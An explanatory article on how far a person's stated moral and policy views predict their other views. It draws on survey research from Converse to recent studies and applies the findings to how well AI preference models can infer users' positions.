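# Inferring a person's moral and policy views from their other views

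## What it means to predict one view from another

Since at least the 1960s, political scientists have used surveys to study how well a person's opinion on one question predicts their opinion on another. AI developers now face the same problem when they train models to predict which answer or policy a particular person would favour. No one tells a model their views on everything, so the model has to infer the rest from the views they have stated. Its accuracy depends on how strongly opinions correlate in real people, and on whether the model has learned the strength of those correlations correctly.

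Suppose a user tells an assistant that they favour stricter gun control, and a week later asks for help thinking through a carbon tax. The assistant has to guess where they stand on climate policy. A view on guns doesn't entail a view on the climate, but most people who follow American politics would guess that this user wants climate action, and some evidence supports the guess. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) had 376 US adults rate their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. Agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the sample by 198 to 85, so the figure for the whole country could well differ.

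An *issue* is one moral or policy question on which people can take different positions, such as gun control or climate policy. Related issues form a *domain*, such as the environment or sexual morality. A *preference model* is any model that predicts which answer, policy or reply a person would favour. The reward models that developers use to train assistants are one kind. To test a preference model, a researcher takes a person who has answered many questions, hides some of the answers from the model, and compares the model's guesses with these *withheld answers*.

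### Constraint

The usual name for the dependence of one view on another is *constraint*, a term from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) defined it as "the success we would have in predicting" a person's other attitudes from one attitude they hold. In his example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries and a steeply progressive income tax. Constraint comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it as an average over many people, most simply with a correlation.

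Converse also gave the word a dynamic sense: the probability that a change in one of a person's ideas would require some compensating change elsewhere in their outlook. Guessing an unstated view requires only the static sense. If gun views and climate views are strongly correlated in a population, one can be used to guess the other, even if a person who changes their mind about guns would keep the same views on climate.

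In Converse's account, logic explains little of the constraint between views on different issues, such as guns and carbon. Nobody can coherently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance all at once, yet he reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to insist on lower taxes. He attributed most of the constraint to social sources. People in similar positions share interests and information, and a small number of politically active people assemble ideas into packages, which others then pick up as natural wholes. People can learn "what goes with what" in this way without learning why. The packages also change. The American temperance movement seemed to Converse a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left. So a preference model that links gun control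 to climate policy has mostly learned a fact about a particular country in a particular period, and it could be badly wrong about a user from somewhere else.

### From a correlation to a success rate

A correlation of 0.5 sounds like a lot or a little depending on the reader's training. It is easier to judge as a success rate. Imagine that each person has a position on a continuous scale for each issue, running from strongly against to strongly in favour, and call the correlation between the two positions r. This is the *latent* correlation, latent because a survey records only a coarse answer and never the position itself. Now cut each scale at its median, so that half the population counts as for and half as against. The model hears which side a person is on for guns and guesses the same side for climate. Its chance of being right is

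1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the underlying result: the chance that both positions fall below their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. By symmetry the chance that both fall above is the same, and adding the two gives the formula. The result is a nineteenth-century one, which Meyer traces to Stieltjes in 1889 and SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* to Sheppard in 1898.

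The arcsine can be derived by plotting each person as a point, with their gun position on the horizontal axis and the part of their climate position that is independent of it on the vertical axis. With both axes scaled to the same spread, the points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. One straight line through the centre divides the two gun camps, and another divides the two climate camps. People who are on opposite sides for the two issues fall in two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge has an angle of arccos(r), so it gets thinner as the correlation rises. The guess is therefore wrong for a share arccos(r)/π of people and right for the remaining 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

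| Latent correlation | Chance of the same side | Extra correct guesses per 100 people, compared with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 30 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 40 |

A correlation of 0.2 can be statistically beyond doubt in a large survey and still be nearly useless for guessing one person's view. At 0.5, the guess is wrong for one person in three. Guessing right for nine people in ten requires a correlation of about 0.95. With Ma and Powell's correlation of 0.58, roughly 70% of guesses would be right, perhaps slightly more, because answers on a five-point scale usually understate the underlying correlation a little.

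All of this assumes joint normality, meaning that both positions, and every weighted sum of the two, follow a bell curve. The assumption fails if people form two hostile camps with nobody in between. It also fails if the two views are strongly correlated among people who follow politics but barely correlated among everyone else. The formula's success rate may then be about right on average, but too low for people who follow politics and too high for the rest. The formula also assumes that opinion is evenly split, which isn't true of many issues.

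### Three yardsticks

Suppose that 80% of a population backs climate action, the population is evenly split on gun control, and the latent correlation is still 0.5. Under joint normality, about 91% of gun-control supporters and 69% of opponents back climate action, so the best prediction for everyone is that they back it. A model that makes the best use of the gun-control answer will therefore be 80% accurate, the same as a model that ignores the answer and predicts support for everyone. A model that always predicts the same side on both issues will be only 61% accurate. Someone who hears "80% accurate" without knowing that 80% of the population backs climate action will probably conclude that the model has learned something about its users.

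Hence the need for a yardstick, and the simplest is *the most common answer*: the score from giving every person the reply that most people gave. A model has to beat this before its accuracy says anything about individuals. (Accuracy is also a blunt measure here. The gun answer did carry information, since it moved the probability from 80% to 91% or 69%, and a score that rewards well-judged probabilities would have picked that up.)

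A guess based on *demographics or party* is a harder baseline to beat. Gun views might predict climate views only because both follow party. If each correlates at 0.7 with a person's position between the two parties, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Adding gun views to a model that already includes party position would then not improve its predictions of climate views. Beating this baseline shows that a person's stated views add information beyond their demographics or party, which matters if the point of asking people for their views is to treat them as more than members of a group.

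The benchmark at the other end is *the person's own consistency*. People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and it would be unreasonable to expect a model to match a person's answers much better than the person does. Researchers measure this consistency with *test-retest reliability*, the correlation between people's answers to a question and their answers when asked again. It can be surprisingly low. In Converse's panel data, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side both times, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between people's views and their views two years later.

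Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, report all three yardsticks for one set of withheld answers. Their 1,052 US participants answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing would have matched 35% of the answers, and the most common answer matched 59.3%. A language model matched 60.4% when given only a person's demographic profile, and 72.8% when given the person's other survey answers and a two-hour interview. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

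It is fairer to compare the fully informed model's 72.8% with the 59.3% reached by predicting the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual. The participants' own consistency was 79.5%, which leaves about 20 points to gain. The fully informed model gained two thirds of them, and the demographic profile gained about one point. The model's score can also be correctly described as 92% of the participants' own consistency, but this overstates the benefit of knowing about the individual, because predicting the most common answer already reaches 75% of that consistency.

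How consistently a person answers the same questions in two interviews is a rough measure of reliability, because some people really do change their minds in between and a retest counts that as unreliability. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) therefore treats the human retest figure as a lower bound on reliability. A gap of two weeks between interviews leaves much less room for real change than Converse's two years.

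The other reason is that a model can, in principle, beat it. Suppose people have a settled view on a yes-or-no question but give the opposite answer one time in ten, through haste or misreading. If asked twice, they give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted their settled view would match 90% of their answers, because its predictions would contain no such slips. A similar result holds for correlations. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, the correlation between observed and true scores is the square root of the reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, a 2026 paper on how well neural networks predict people's ratings of images, sets out this result. Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 on questions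 with ordered answers, so a model that predicted each person's settled position exactly could reach a correlation of about 0.87.

Unreliable answers also limit constraint. Converse pointed out that if people's answers on one issue are unstable, no other issue can predict them well, not even a stable one. If the settled positions on two issues correlate at 0.8 and each question has a reliability of 0.76, the answers will correlate at only 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The success rate then falls from 80% to 71% by the same-side formula. Weak prediction may therefore mean that two views are only weakly related, or only that people answered carelessly.

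### Correlation, prediction and permission

Discussions of preference models often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that views correlate across a population, that a model can predict where a given person stands, and that the model may act on its prediction.

A correlation between two views describes a population, and Converse was explicit that we can learn little from it about how any one person's beliefs fit together. Someone may favour gun control because of a death in the family and oppose carbon taxes because they drive a truck for a living, and both views may be settled and well thought out. A model that predicts support for carbon taxes from support for gun control would be wrong about that person, even though the correlation still holds across the population.

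To show that a model can predict individuals, researchers need withheld answers and the yardsticks above, but even a good score doesn't show whether the model has learned how strongly the views are correlated. Suppose the true latent correlation is 0.5 and a model has learned 0.9. If each issue divides people evenly, the model will make the same guesses as one that has learned the right value, and both will be right for the same 67% of people. But the first model will give its guesses a probability of 86%. The mistake shows up only in the stated probabilities or in the pattern of answers across many simulated people. Park and colleagues make the related point that a simulation may predict each person's answers well and still overstate how strongly attitudes are correlated in the population.

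Whether an assistant may act on a guess about a user's views depends on how it uses the guess. If it is deciding which of two articles on carbon taxes to list first, a success rate of 70% may be enough. If it drafts a letter to the user's representative and assumes the user's position, three letters in ten will argue for the wrong side, when the assistant could have asked the user in one sentence. Better predictions make such mistakes rarer but increase two other risks. Ma and Powell warn that fitting assistants to users' existing attitudes could create echo chambers, and that knowing what someone already believes is often useful for persuading or manipulating them.

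## Surveys of the public: how far one policy view predicts another

Most evidence on how well one policy view predicts another comes from surveys of Americans. Much of the argument over how to interpret it goes back to Converse, who compared politicians' views with voters' and found that only the politicians' views predicted one another.

### Candidates and voters in 1958

One of his groups consisted of candidates for Congress in the 1958 elections, and the other was a cross-section of the national electorate in the same year. Both answered comparable questions on seven issues. Four were domestic, such as federal aid to education, and three were foreign, such as economic aid to other countries. For every pair of answers Converse calculated a coefficient that, like a correlation, is 0 when one answer is no guide to the other. (It isn't an ordinary correlation, so the same-side formula doesn't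 apply to it.) His averages were:

| Pair of answers | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Voters' domestic views were slightly worse guides to each other than candidates' domestic views were to their foreign ones.

Some of the links among voters also ran in the opposite direction from those among the candidates. In the 1950s American liberals generally favoured both federal aid to education and an active role for the country abroad. The coefficient between these two positions was 0.35 among the candidates but −0.17 among voters. Using the politicians' pattern to predict voters' views would therefore have been less accurate than assuming no connection.

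Converse rejected the explanation that ordinary people have well-organised views but each organises them differently, so that the links cancel out in the average. He argued that if this were so, people would give the same answers when interviewed again, but only about thirteen in twenty even took the same side. He had no repeat interviews with members of Congress, but he estimated from the consistency of their votes on comparable bills that eighteen in twenty would take the same side again.

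Converse's panel was interviewed three times over four years, and people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second answers would have been the better guide. He concluded that on any issue, some people had a fixed opinion and the rest answered more or less at random. Under this "black and white" model, if thirteen in twenty people repeat their answer, about 30% have a fixed opinion. All of them repeat their answer, and half of the other 70% repeat theirs by luck, which makes 65%. The model fitted a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power almost perfectly, and he estimated that under 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well.

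Different people had real opinions on different issues. Someone who cared about civil rights might ignore foreign aid, or the reverse. Converse called the people with a real opinion on an issue its *issue public*. Among people who belonged to the issue publics of both issues in a pair, the two views tended to correlate much more strongly. For a preference model, this suggests but doesn't prove that an opinion a user volunteers is a better basis for inference than one given in answer to a questionnaire.

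### Bad questions or missing opinions

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), credit Christopher Achen with the main objection. He argued in 1975 that people with stable attitudes will still give volatile answers if a survey measures those attitudes badly. This would also explain the odd pattern in Converse's panel. If every answer is a settled position plus a fresh error, answers from any two interviews share only the settled position, so the first and third answers will correlate as strongly as the second and third.

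Converse had already considered whether his questions were poor, and he replied that they worked well for some people. Respondents who had brought up a controversy unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave far more stable answers on that issue. He thought reliability depended on the respondent as well as the question, so the same question could be perfectly reliable for one group and worthless for another. The difference in stability is decent evidence against blaming the wording alone. But people who care about an issue may also read the question more carefully, so it doesn't show that everyone else lacked a view.

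The two readings have different consequences for a preference model. If the problem is noise, people have settled views, and asking more questions will help to find them. If many people have no view, the model will still guess one for them.

The usual remedy for noise is to ask several questions on a subject and average the answers. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this with policy questions and found more constraint between domains, and Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, confirmed that the constraint rises with the number of questions in the average. Their own data make it possible to work out roughly how much. They used the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, and covered 47 issues between 1972 and 2004. Two questions from the same domain correlated at 0.23 on average, and two from different domains at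 0.12. If every pair were typical, then the average of k questions from one domain would correlate with the average of k questions from another at

0.12k / (1 + 0.23(k − 1))

The correlation is 0.12 between single questions, 0.31 between averages of five questions, 0.39 between averages of ten, and never more than 0.52, however many are averaged. So the same survey can make the public look almost unconstrained or moderately constrained, depending on whether the analyst correlates single answers or averages.

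Averaging answers is the right way to find out whether economic conservatives tend to be cultural conservatives. It is less useful for predicting a person's view on a particular issue, because it removes real opinions along with the noise. Someone may lean left on most economic matters and still dislike trade unions, and averaging treats that dislike as error. On the same figures, even an average over an unlimited number of questions in one domain would correlate at only 0.25 with a single answer in another, which is enough to predict which side a person takes on that question 58% of the time.

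### Ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability

Researchers need to ask the same people about many issues at least twice to measure how much of the variation in answers is noise and how much is real but peculiar to one issue. Lauderdale and colleagues used a survey by the political scientist David Broockman that did this. In January 2014, 1,137 Americans answered 13 policy questions on subjects such as taxes, health care, gun control and abortion, and 513 of them answered again in late February. Each question offered seven concrete policies. The middle one was the status quo, the options on either side of it matched the typical positions of the two parties, and the rest were more extreme. Concrete options limit a common error in which people with the same view choose different answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

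Their model of an answer is

Y* = βθ + ν + ε

Y* is a person's position on one issue in one interview, on a continuous scale that nobody observes. The person picks whichever of the seven options covers that position. The person's ideal point, θ, is a single number that stays the same across all issues and both interviews. Each issue has its own β, which is large if positions on the issue depend heavily on the ideal point. The product βθ is therefore the *ideological* part of the position, only in the sense that the person's other views predict it.

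The term ν is the *idiosyncratic* part, a stable opinion that the person's other opinions do not predict. Each person has a separate ν for each issue, and it is the same in both interviews. The last term, ε, is the *unstable* part, which is new each time a person answers. It covers misreadings, random answers and passing considerations, as well as any real change of mind during the six weeks or so between interviews.

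We can separate these parts because different pairs of answers share different parts. A person's answers on two different issues share only the ideal point, so the correlations between issues determine β. Answers to the same question in both interviews share the ideal point and ν, so any extra similarity between them is idiosyncrasy. Any change between interviews is instability. The model treats the parts as independent, so their variances add up. Since θ has a variance of 1 across the population, the total variance for an issue is β² + ω² + σ², where ω² and σ² are the variances of ν and ε. Ideology's share is β² divided by that total.

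On average across the issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation (95% interval: 11% to 17%), idiosyncratic views for 42% (38% to 45%) and instability for 45% (41% to 48%). The shares sum to 101% because of rounding.

These figures partly support both sides of the old dispute. Nearly half the variation disappears within weeks, which is a lot for questions about prominent national issues. But the idiosyncratic share is three times the ideological one, and Converse had ruled out views that were stable but unconnected to anything else. The six-week interval was much shorter than his two years, so some opinions counted as stable here might not have lasted as long as his test required. Even so, it would be hard to maintain that people whose views don't fit a pattern mostly have no views.

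Views on an issue could be stable without being predictable. The four most ideological issues concerned the size of government: Medicare (public health insurance for older Americans), taxes, Social Security and health care. The four most stable were immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care. People had firm opinions on immigration and marijuana, but their positions on a single left-right dimension barely predicted those opinions. Views on unions were both unstable and poorly predicted by that dimension. It is therefore useful for an assistant to ask about an issue like immigration, since the answer would be hard to infer and will probably last.

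Lauderdale and colleagues tested how much the result depended on their method. Giving each person an ideal point on each of two dimensions raised ideology's share from 14% to 24% and left instability unchanged, so the increase came from variation previously counted as idiosyncrasy. Merging the answer options into "less", "the same" and "more" than the status quo raised ideology's share to 20%, this time by reducing instability's share. People are evidently more consistent about which direction they want policy to move than about how far.

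To test whether the model would find little ideology in any group, the researchers also applied it to state legislators, whom Broockman had surveyed once on some of the same issues. On the issues that both groups were asked about, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens. The model can therefore find structure when it exists, and Converse's contrast between politicians and the public still held more than fifty years later.

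Within the public, there was a smaller contrast between people who knew more and less about politics. Lauderdale and colleagues split the respondents at the median score on the survey's eight factual questions about politics. Ideology accounted for 23% of the variation in the more knowledgeable half and 12% in the other half, while instability accounted for 38% and 51%. The more knowledgeable half thus gave steadier and more ideological answers, but the remaining, idiosyncratic share of the variation was about the same in both halves, at 39% and 37%.

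Views on guns and unions were the best predictors of other views among the less knowledgeable half, but some of the worst among the more knowledgeable half. A model that gave a gun-control answer the same weight for everyone would therefore weight it wrongly for one half or the other.

### How often the guess would be right

The same-side formula converts the shares into success rates. Suppose that every issue has the average shares, that opinion divides evenly, and that a preference model is given the direction in which each issue leans. With total variance set to 1, answers on two different issues then correlate at 0.14, because ideology is all they have in common. A person's side on one issue therefore predicts their side on another correctly 54% of the time. The person's exact ideal point would correlate with each answer at √0.14, or 0.37, which would raise the success rate to 62%. Their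 answer to the same question six weeks earlier correlates with the new one at 0.55, because everything except the unstable 45% carries over, and it predicts the right side about 69% of the time.

The same calculation works for the subgroups:

| Group | From one other issue | From an exactly known ideal point | From the person's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 54% | 62% | 69% |
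| Less politically knowledgeable | 54% | 61% | 66% |
| More politically knowledgeable | 57% | 66% | 71% |
| State legislators | 69% | 77% | surveyed only once |

One other view from a state legislator is thus about as informative as an ordinary citizen's own previous answer to the same question.

A person's ideal point can only be estimated. An estimate from twelve other answers, each with the average ideological share, would correlate with the true ideal point at about 0.81 and bring the success rate to about 60%. A dozen questions therefore provide most of the small predictive benefit available from a single dimension. Adding a second dimension would help more than asking further questions about the first, and if both were known exactly, the rate would be about 66%. Even a prediction based on a person's settled position on the issue itself would match the side of their answer only 77% of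 the time, because slips can't be predicted.

If Achen were entirely right and all the instability were measurement error, removing that error would leave ideology accounting for a quarter of the remaining variation (14 parts out of 56). One settled view would then predict which side a person takes on another issue 58% of the time, and the person's ideal point would predict it 67% of the time. Better measurement would improve the guess by a few points, but most of the difficulty would remain because most of what people stably believe about an issue is specific to that issue.

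All these rates assume joint normality and even division. They also describe an average issue, so predictions between taxes and Medicare would be better and predictions about unions worse. The table may slightly understate how often one can guess a person's side, since merging the options on each side raised the ideological share to 20%. With that share, the three rates for all citizens become 56%, 65% and 71%. But the rates may be too high for the whole public, because the people who returned for the second interview knew slightly more about politics than those who didn't. They may also be too high for less prominent issues, on which Lauderdale and colleagues expect views to be less ideological and less stable.

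### Closer to party, hardly closer to each other

American politicians have moved apart since the 1970s, so older figures might understate how much a voter's views now depend on one another. Baldassarri and Gelman looked for such a trend from 1972 to 2004 by measuring how people's views on each issue correlated with their party identification and with their views on each other issue. Few questions appeared in every survey, so they fitted a multilevel model, which estimates a separate level and trend for each correlation while pooling information across all of them.

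The average correlation between an issue and party was 0.17, and it rose by 0.05 per decade. It rose fastest for moral issues such as abortion, by 0.08 per decade from almost nothing in the early 1970s. A correlation of 0.17 means that guessing a person's side of an issue from their party would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The article incorrectly describes it as party predicting 17% of people's opinions. The average correlation between two issues was 0.15 and rose by only 0.02 per decade. It rose no faster for issues in different domains than for issues in the same domain.

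Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that voters had mostly kept their opinions and sorted themselves into parties that had become easier to tell apart. That may be right, but the difference between the two trends is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If party were the only link between two issues, their correlation would be the product of each issue's correlation with party. When both of those rise from 0.17 to 0.22 over a decade, the product rises from 0.03 to 0.05, which matches the observed increase of 0.02. So the correlations between issues would have grown very slowly even if voters had also been adjusting their opinions to fit their party. To tell the two processes apart, researchers need to follow the same people over time or change one of their views in an experiment.

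Party identification can account for only about 0.03 of the average correlation of 0.15 between issues, so a typical pair of issues would still correlate at about 0.12 after allowing for it. A person's stated views therefore give a preference model information about their other views that their party doesn't, although there is little of it for any one pair of issues.

Party is a particularly poor basis for inferring all of a person's views. In the 2004 survey, 40% of respondents identified with or leaned towards the Republicans, but only 6% of all respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative, opposed abortion at least in part, and took conservative positions on affirmative action and health insurance. A model that predicted all of these views for every Republican would have been wrong about at least one of them for 85% of Republicans. The corresponding figure for Democrats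 was nearly 90%.

Some groups differed from the average. People with a strong interest in politics had more closely linked views, and on civil rights and moral issues their views became aligned with their party faster than other people's did. On the same issues, the views of the richest third of the population grew more consistent, while those of the poorest third changed little and, on civil rights, may have become less consistent. Region and churchgoing mattered less than Baldassarri and Gelman thought readers would expect. On moral issues, southerners and regular churchgoers followed much the same trend as everyone else.

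The series stops in 2004, so it can't show whether views have become more closely linked since. As a rough check, the ideological share of 14% in the 2014 data implies an average correlation of about 0.14 between issues, close to the 0.15 in the earlier series. The questions and the measure differ, so a modest rise could easily have gone unnoticed. Ma and Powell's correlation of 0.58 between views on guns and the climate does suggest a rise, since it is nearly four standard deviations above the earlier average for pairs of issues. But it comes from one pair of agree-disagree statements in a sample that leaned heavily Democratic, and it's unclear how much of the gap reflects a real change in the country.

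### Where the links weaken or reverse

Predictions between economic and cultural issues are weak. Someone's views on taxes, for example, are a fair guide to their views on Medicare but a poor guide to their views on abortion. In the National Election Study, Baldassarri and Gelman found average correlations of 0.25 between two economic issues and 0.18 between two moral ones, but only 0.11 between issues from different domains. The gain from a second dimension in the 2014 data also suggests that one left-right scale misses a good deal, even in a country with two parties.

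In other countries, even the direction of the link can change. *Beyond constraint* (Bertero, 2025) summarises a comparison of 99 countries by Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019), which found that a positive correlation between economic and cultural conservatism is uncommon. In most of the countries, the correlation was weak or absent. In others, particularly post-communist ones, people with conservative social views tended to be further left on the economy. Bertero's explanation is close to Converse's, namely that political leaders in different countries assemble different packages of positions.

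A reversed link between views does more damage than a missing one, because a model that relies on it does worse than chance instead of merely no better. Suppose a model has learned from American data that economic and cultural views correlate at 0.3, and a developer deploys it in a country where they correlate at −0.3. The model would pick the right side 60% of the time in the United States but only 40% of the time in the other country. It would be equally confident in both places, and a single user's answer would not reveal the problem.

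Even within one country, people may disagree about which views belong together. Bertero distinguishes the *tightness* of a belief system, meaning how strongly its views correlate, from *consensus*, meaning how far different people link the views in the same way. An average correlation over the whole population mixes the two. If two issues correlate at 0.5 in half the population and at −0.5 in the other half, and both halves have the same average positions, the overall correlation is zero. The issues then look unrelated, even though a person's view on one would help predict their view on the other if we knew which half they belonged to.

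Consensus might be low in Italy, because its parties combine policies in different ways. The right-wing parties Fratelli d'Italia and Lega combine cultural conservatism with flat taxes and scepticism about redistribution. The Five Star Movement is culturally progressive and favours redistribution, but opposes free-trade deals. Bertero used a survey of 2,253 Italians, from the month after the 2022 general election, that asked about euthanasia, same-sex marriage, abortion, redistribution, economic globalisation, and citizenship for migrants' children born in Italy. Views on euthanasia, same-sex marriage and abortion were closely linked. Support for globalisation and support for redistribution were negatively linked after controlling for the other answers. A model with two dimensions described the six answers better than a model with one, although neither fitted well by the usual standards.

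He then sorted respondents with *correlational class analysis*, a method that groups people by the pattern of their answers and disregards which side they take. Someone who strongly supports all six items and someone who strongly opposes all six fall into the same class, because both treat the items as a package. The method produced three classes:

| Class | People | Average strength of correlation | How the issues go together |
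|---|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | 517 | about 0.45 | All six positively linked |
| Alternatives | 852 | about 0.35 | Support for globalisation goes with opposition to redistribution, citizenship, same-sex marriage and euthanasia |
| Fragmented | 876 | about 0.25 | Weak links, with negative ones among most of the economic items |

The conventional left-right package thus described the smallest class, the ideologues. A model trained on the ideologues to infer someone's view of redistribution from their view of globalisation would need to make the opposite inference for the other two classes. Bertero notes that an American study by Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014) also found three types, one of which consistently combined progressive and conservative positions.

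Some of the difference between these classes will come from the sorting itself, because the analysis uses the same six answers to sort people and to measure how the classes differ. This would happen even if everyone had the same underlying structure and answered with some noise. A stronger test would define the classes on one set of issues or interviews and check the links on another.

Even if the classes are real, personal characteristics would hardly help a preference model place a new user in one. Sex, age, education, income and political interest together explained about 0.5% of the variation in class membership, on a measure comparable to the share of variance explained. Adding people's self-placement on a left-right scale raised this to 2.9%, while adding their vote instead raised it to 2.2%. Political orientation predicts class better than demographics do, as Bertero emphasises, but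 neither predicts it well. A developer who wanted to know how a particular Italian connects these issues would have to ask that person about several of them.

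## Studies of moral judgement: whether views on one moral question carry to others

Political parties can combine policies in almost any way, which is partly why the links between policy views differ between countries. Moral views might be more predictable, because a single principle can settle many questions. A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being for everyone affected, can work out a position on torture, foreign aid and kidney donation without help from a party. If ordinary people reasoned even roughly like this, a preference model could infer a lot about a person's other moral views from one answer.

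### Harming one person and helping strangers

Psychologists have mostly measured utilitarian thinking with sacrificial dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge into its path. Researchers usually classify a willingness to push as utilitarian. Kahane, Everett and colleagues argued in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017) that this captures only part of utilitarianism. Someone who would push accepts *instrumental harm*, the idea that it can be right to harm or kill innocent people as a means to a better outcome. Utilitarianism also demands *impartial beneficence*, which means giving everyone's well-being equal weight, however distant they are, and promoting it even when that requires great personal sacrifice.

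They built a questionnaire to measure the two separately. They wrote 94 statements, revised them after eleven moral philosophers commented, and gave 77 of them to 960 people online. They then used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. The finished Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has four statements on instrumental harm, including that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five are on impartial beneficence, and one of them is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when effective causes could use it.

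For a utilitarian, both statements follow from the same principle. Yet scores on the two halves of the scale correlated at only 0.04 among the 960 people, and at 0.14 in a second sample of 282. In the second sample, 50 of the 97 people who scored high on instrumental harm also scored high on impartial beneficence, as did 67 of the 185 who scored low on instrumental harm. A model that assumed each person's beneficence score was high or low to match their instrumental harm score would have been right for 168 people, or 60%. Guessing low beneficence for everyone would have been right for 165.

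The choice of statements may have exaggerated this independence. Kahane and colleagues dropped one statement partly because it combined instrumental harm with impartiality, and removing such statements makes the two halves of the scale look less related. But they also gave the 282 people cases that set the greater good against a person's own interests, family or country. Judgements of these cases correlated at 0.50 with impartial beneficence and 0.07 with instrumental harm. Measurement noise probably doesn't explain the independence either. Even if each half of the scale had a reliability of only 0.7, a correlation of 0.14 between scores would imply a correlation of just 0.2 between people's settled views.

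The footbridge case involves no sacrifice by the person answering and no choice between people close to them and people far away. Someone may favour pushing because five deaths are worse than one, yet still think they owe nothing to strangers abroad, or may favour it because harming people doesn't trouble them much. In the sample of 282, psychopathic traits correlated at 0.30 with instrumental harm, while empathic concern correlated at −0.16 with instrumental harm and 0.33 with impartial beneficence. Kahane and colleagues also asked how much of a $100 bonus people would give to a charity for poor countries if their employer doubled the gift. The amount correlated at 0.40 with impartial beneficence and 0.03 with instrumental harm. The bonus was hypothetical, so this is evidence about stated views rather than generosity, but a preference model usually has to predict stated views.

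People who accept breaking one moral rule don't seem more willing to accept breaking others either. Kahane and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who favoured sacrificing one person to save others were no more likely to approve of lying to achieve a better outcome.

Among the 282 participants, those who scored higher on impartial beneficence tended to find the sacrifices in the dilemmas less wrong. The correlation was weak, with a magnitude of 0.21, compared with 0.32 for instrumental harm. *Beyond Trolleyology*, an article on how psychologists use these dilemmas, however, reports that dilemma answers had no reliable link with impartial beneficence.

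The two dimensions may also be much more strongly correlated in other countries. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* used a Chinese version of the scale and reports an internal consistency of 0.89 for all nine statements, 0.79 for the beneficence statements and 0.86 for the harm statements. Internal consistency rises with the correlations among a scale's statements. If answers to every statement vary equally, a value of 0.89 for the full scale implies that the two halves correlate at about 0.7. This may not mean that the participants were utilitarians, though. Agreement counts as utilitarian on all nine statements, so people who tend to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern.

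### Religion, politics and general moral scales

Kahane and colleagues also compared the two dimensions with people's religion and politics, again in the sample of 282:

| | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Economic conservatism | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Social conservatism | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Support for protecting the environment for future people | −0.21 | 0.14 |

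In a sample of this size, a correlation between about -0.12 and 0.12 could easily be due to chance. The others are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. If people were evenly divided on environmental protection, both scores together would correctly predict a person's side about 59% of the time.

The overall utilitarianism score correlated at only 0.02 with economic conservatism and 0.06 with social conservatism, because its two halves, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, are related to conservatism in opposite directions. Democrats scored higher than Republicans on impartial beneficence (3.77 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and lower on instrumental harm (3.25 against 3.70). A preference model that placed users on one line from "utilitarian" to "not utilitarian" would have shown almost no relationship between the trait and politics.

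The link with religion also depends on the moral question. More religious participants were slightly more favourable to impartial beneficence, even though utilitarians have often clashed with churches. Religious and less religious participants differed far more over traditional moral rules, such as those on sexual morality and deserved punishment. Kahane and colleagues measured willingness to reject such rules with six statements, which they left out of the final scale, and found that it correlated at −0.48 with religiosity. A user's view of sexual morality is therefore a fair clue to their religiosity, unlike their view of the footbridge case, which indicates almost nothing about it.

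The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is broader, and scores people on their concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The scores would be useful to a preference model if they improved its predictions of policy views beyond what a person's left-right position alone allows. A correlation between a score and a policy view is not enough to show this. Suppose that concern for purity and opposition to some policy each correlate at 0.5 with conservatism. Their shared link to conservatism would by itself give them a correlation of 0.25. An observed correlation of 0.35 would look useful, but adding the purity score to a model that already included ideology would raise its success rate only from 66.7% to about 67.1%.

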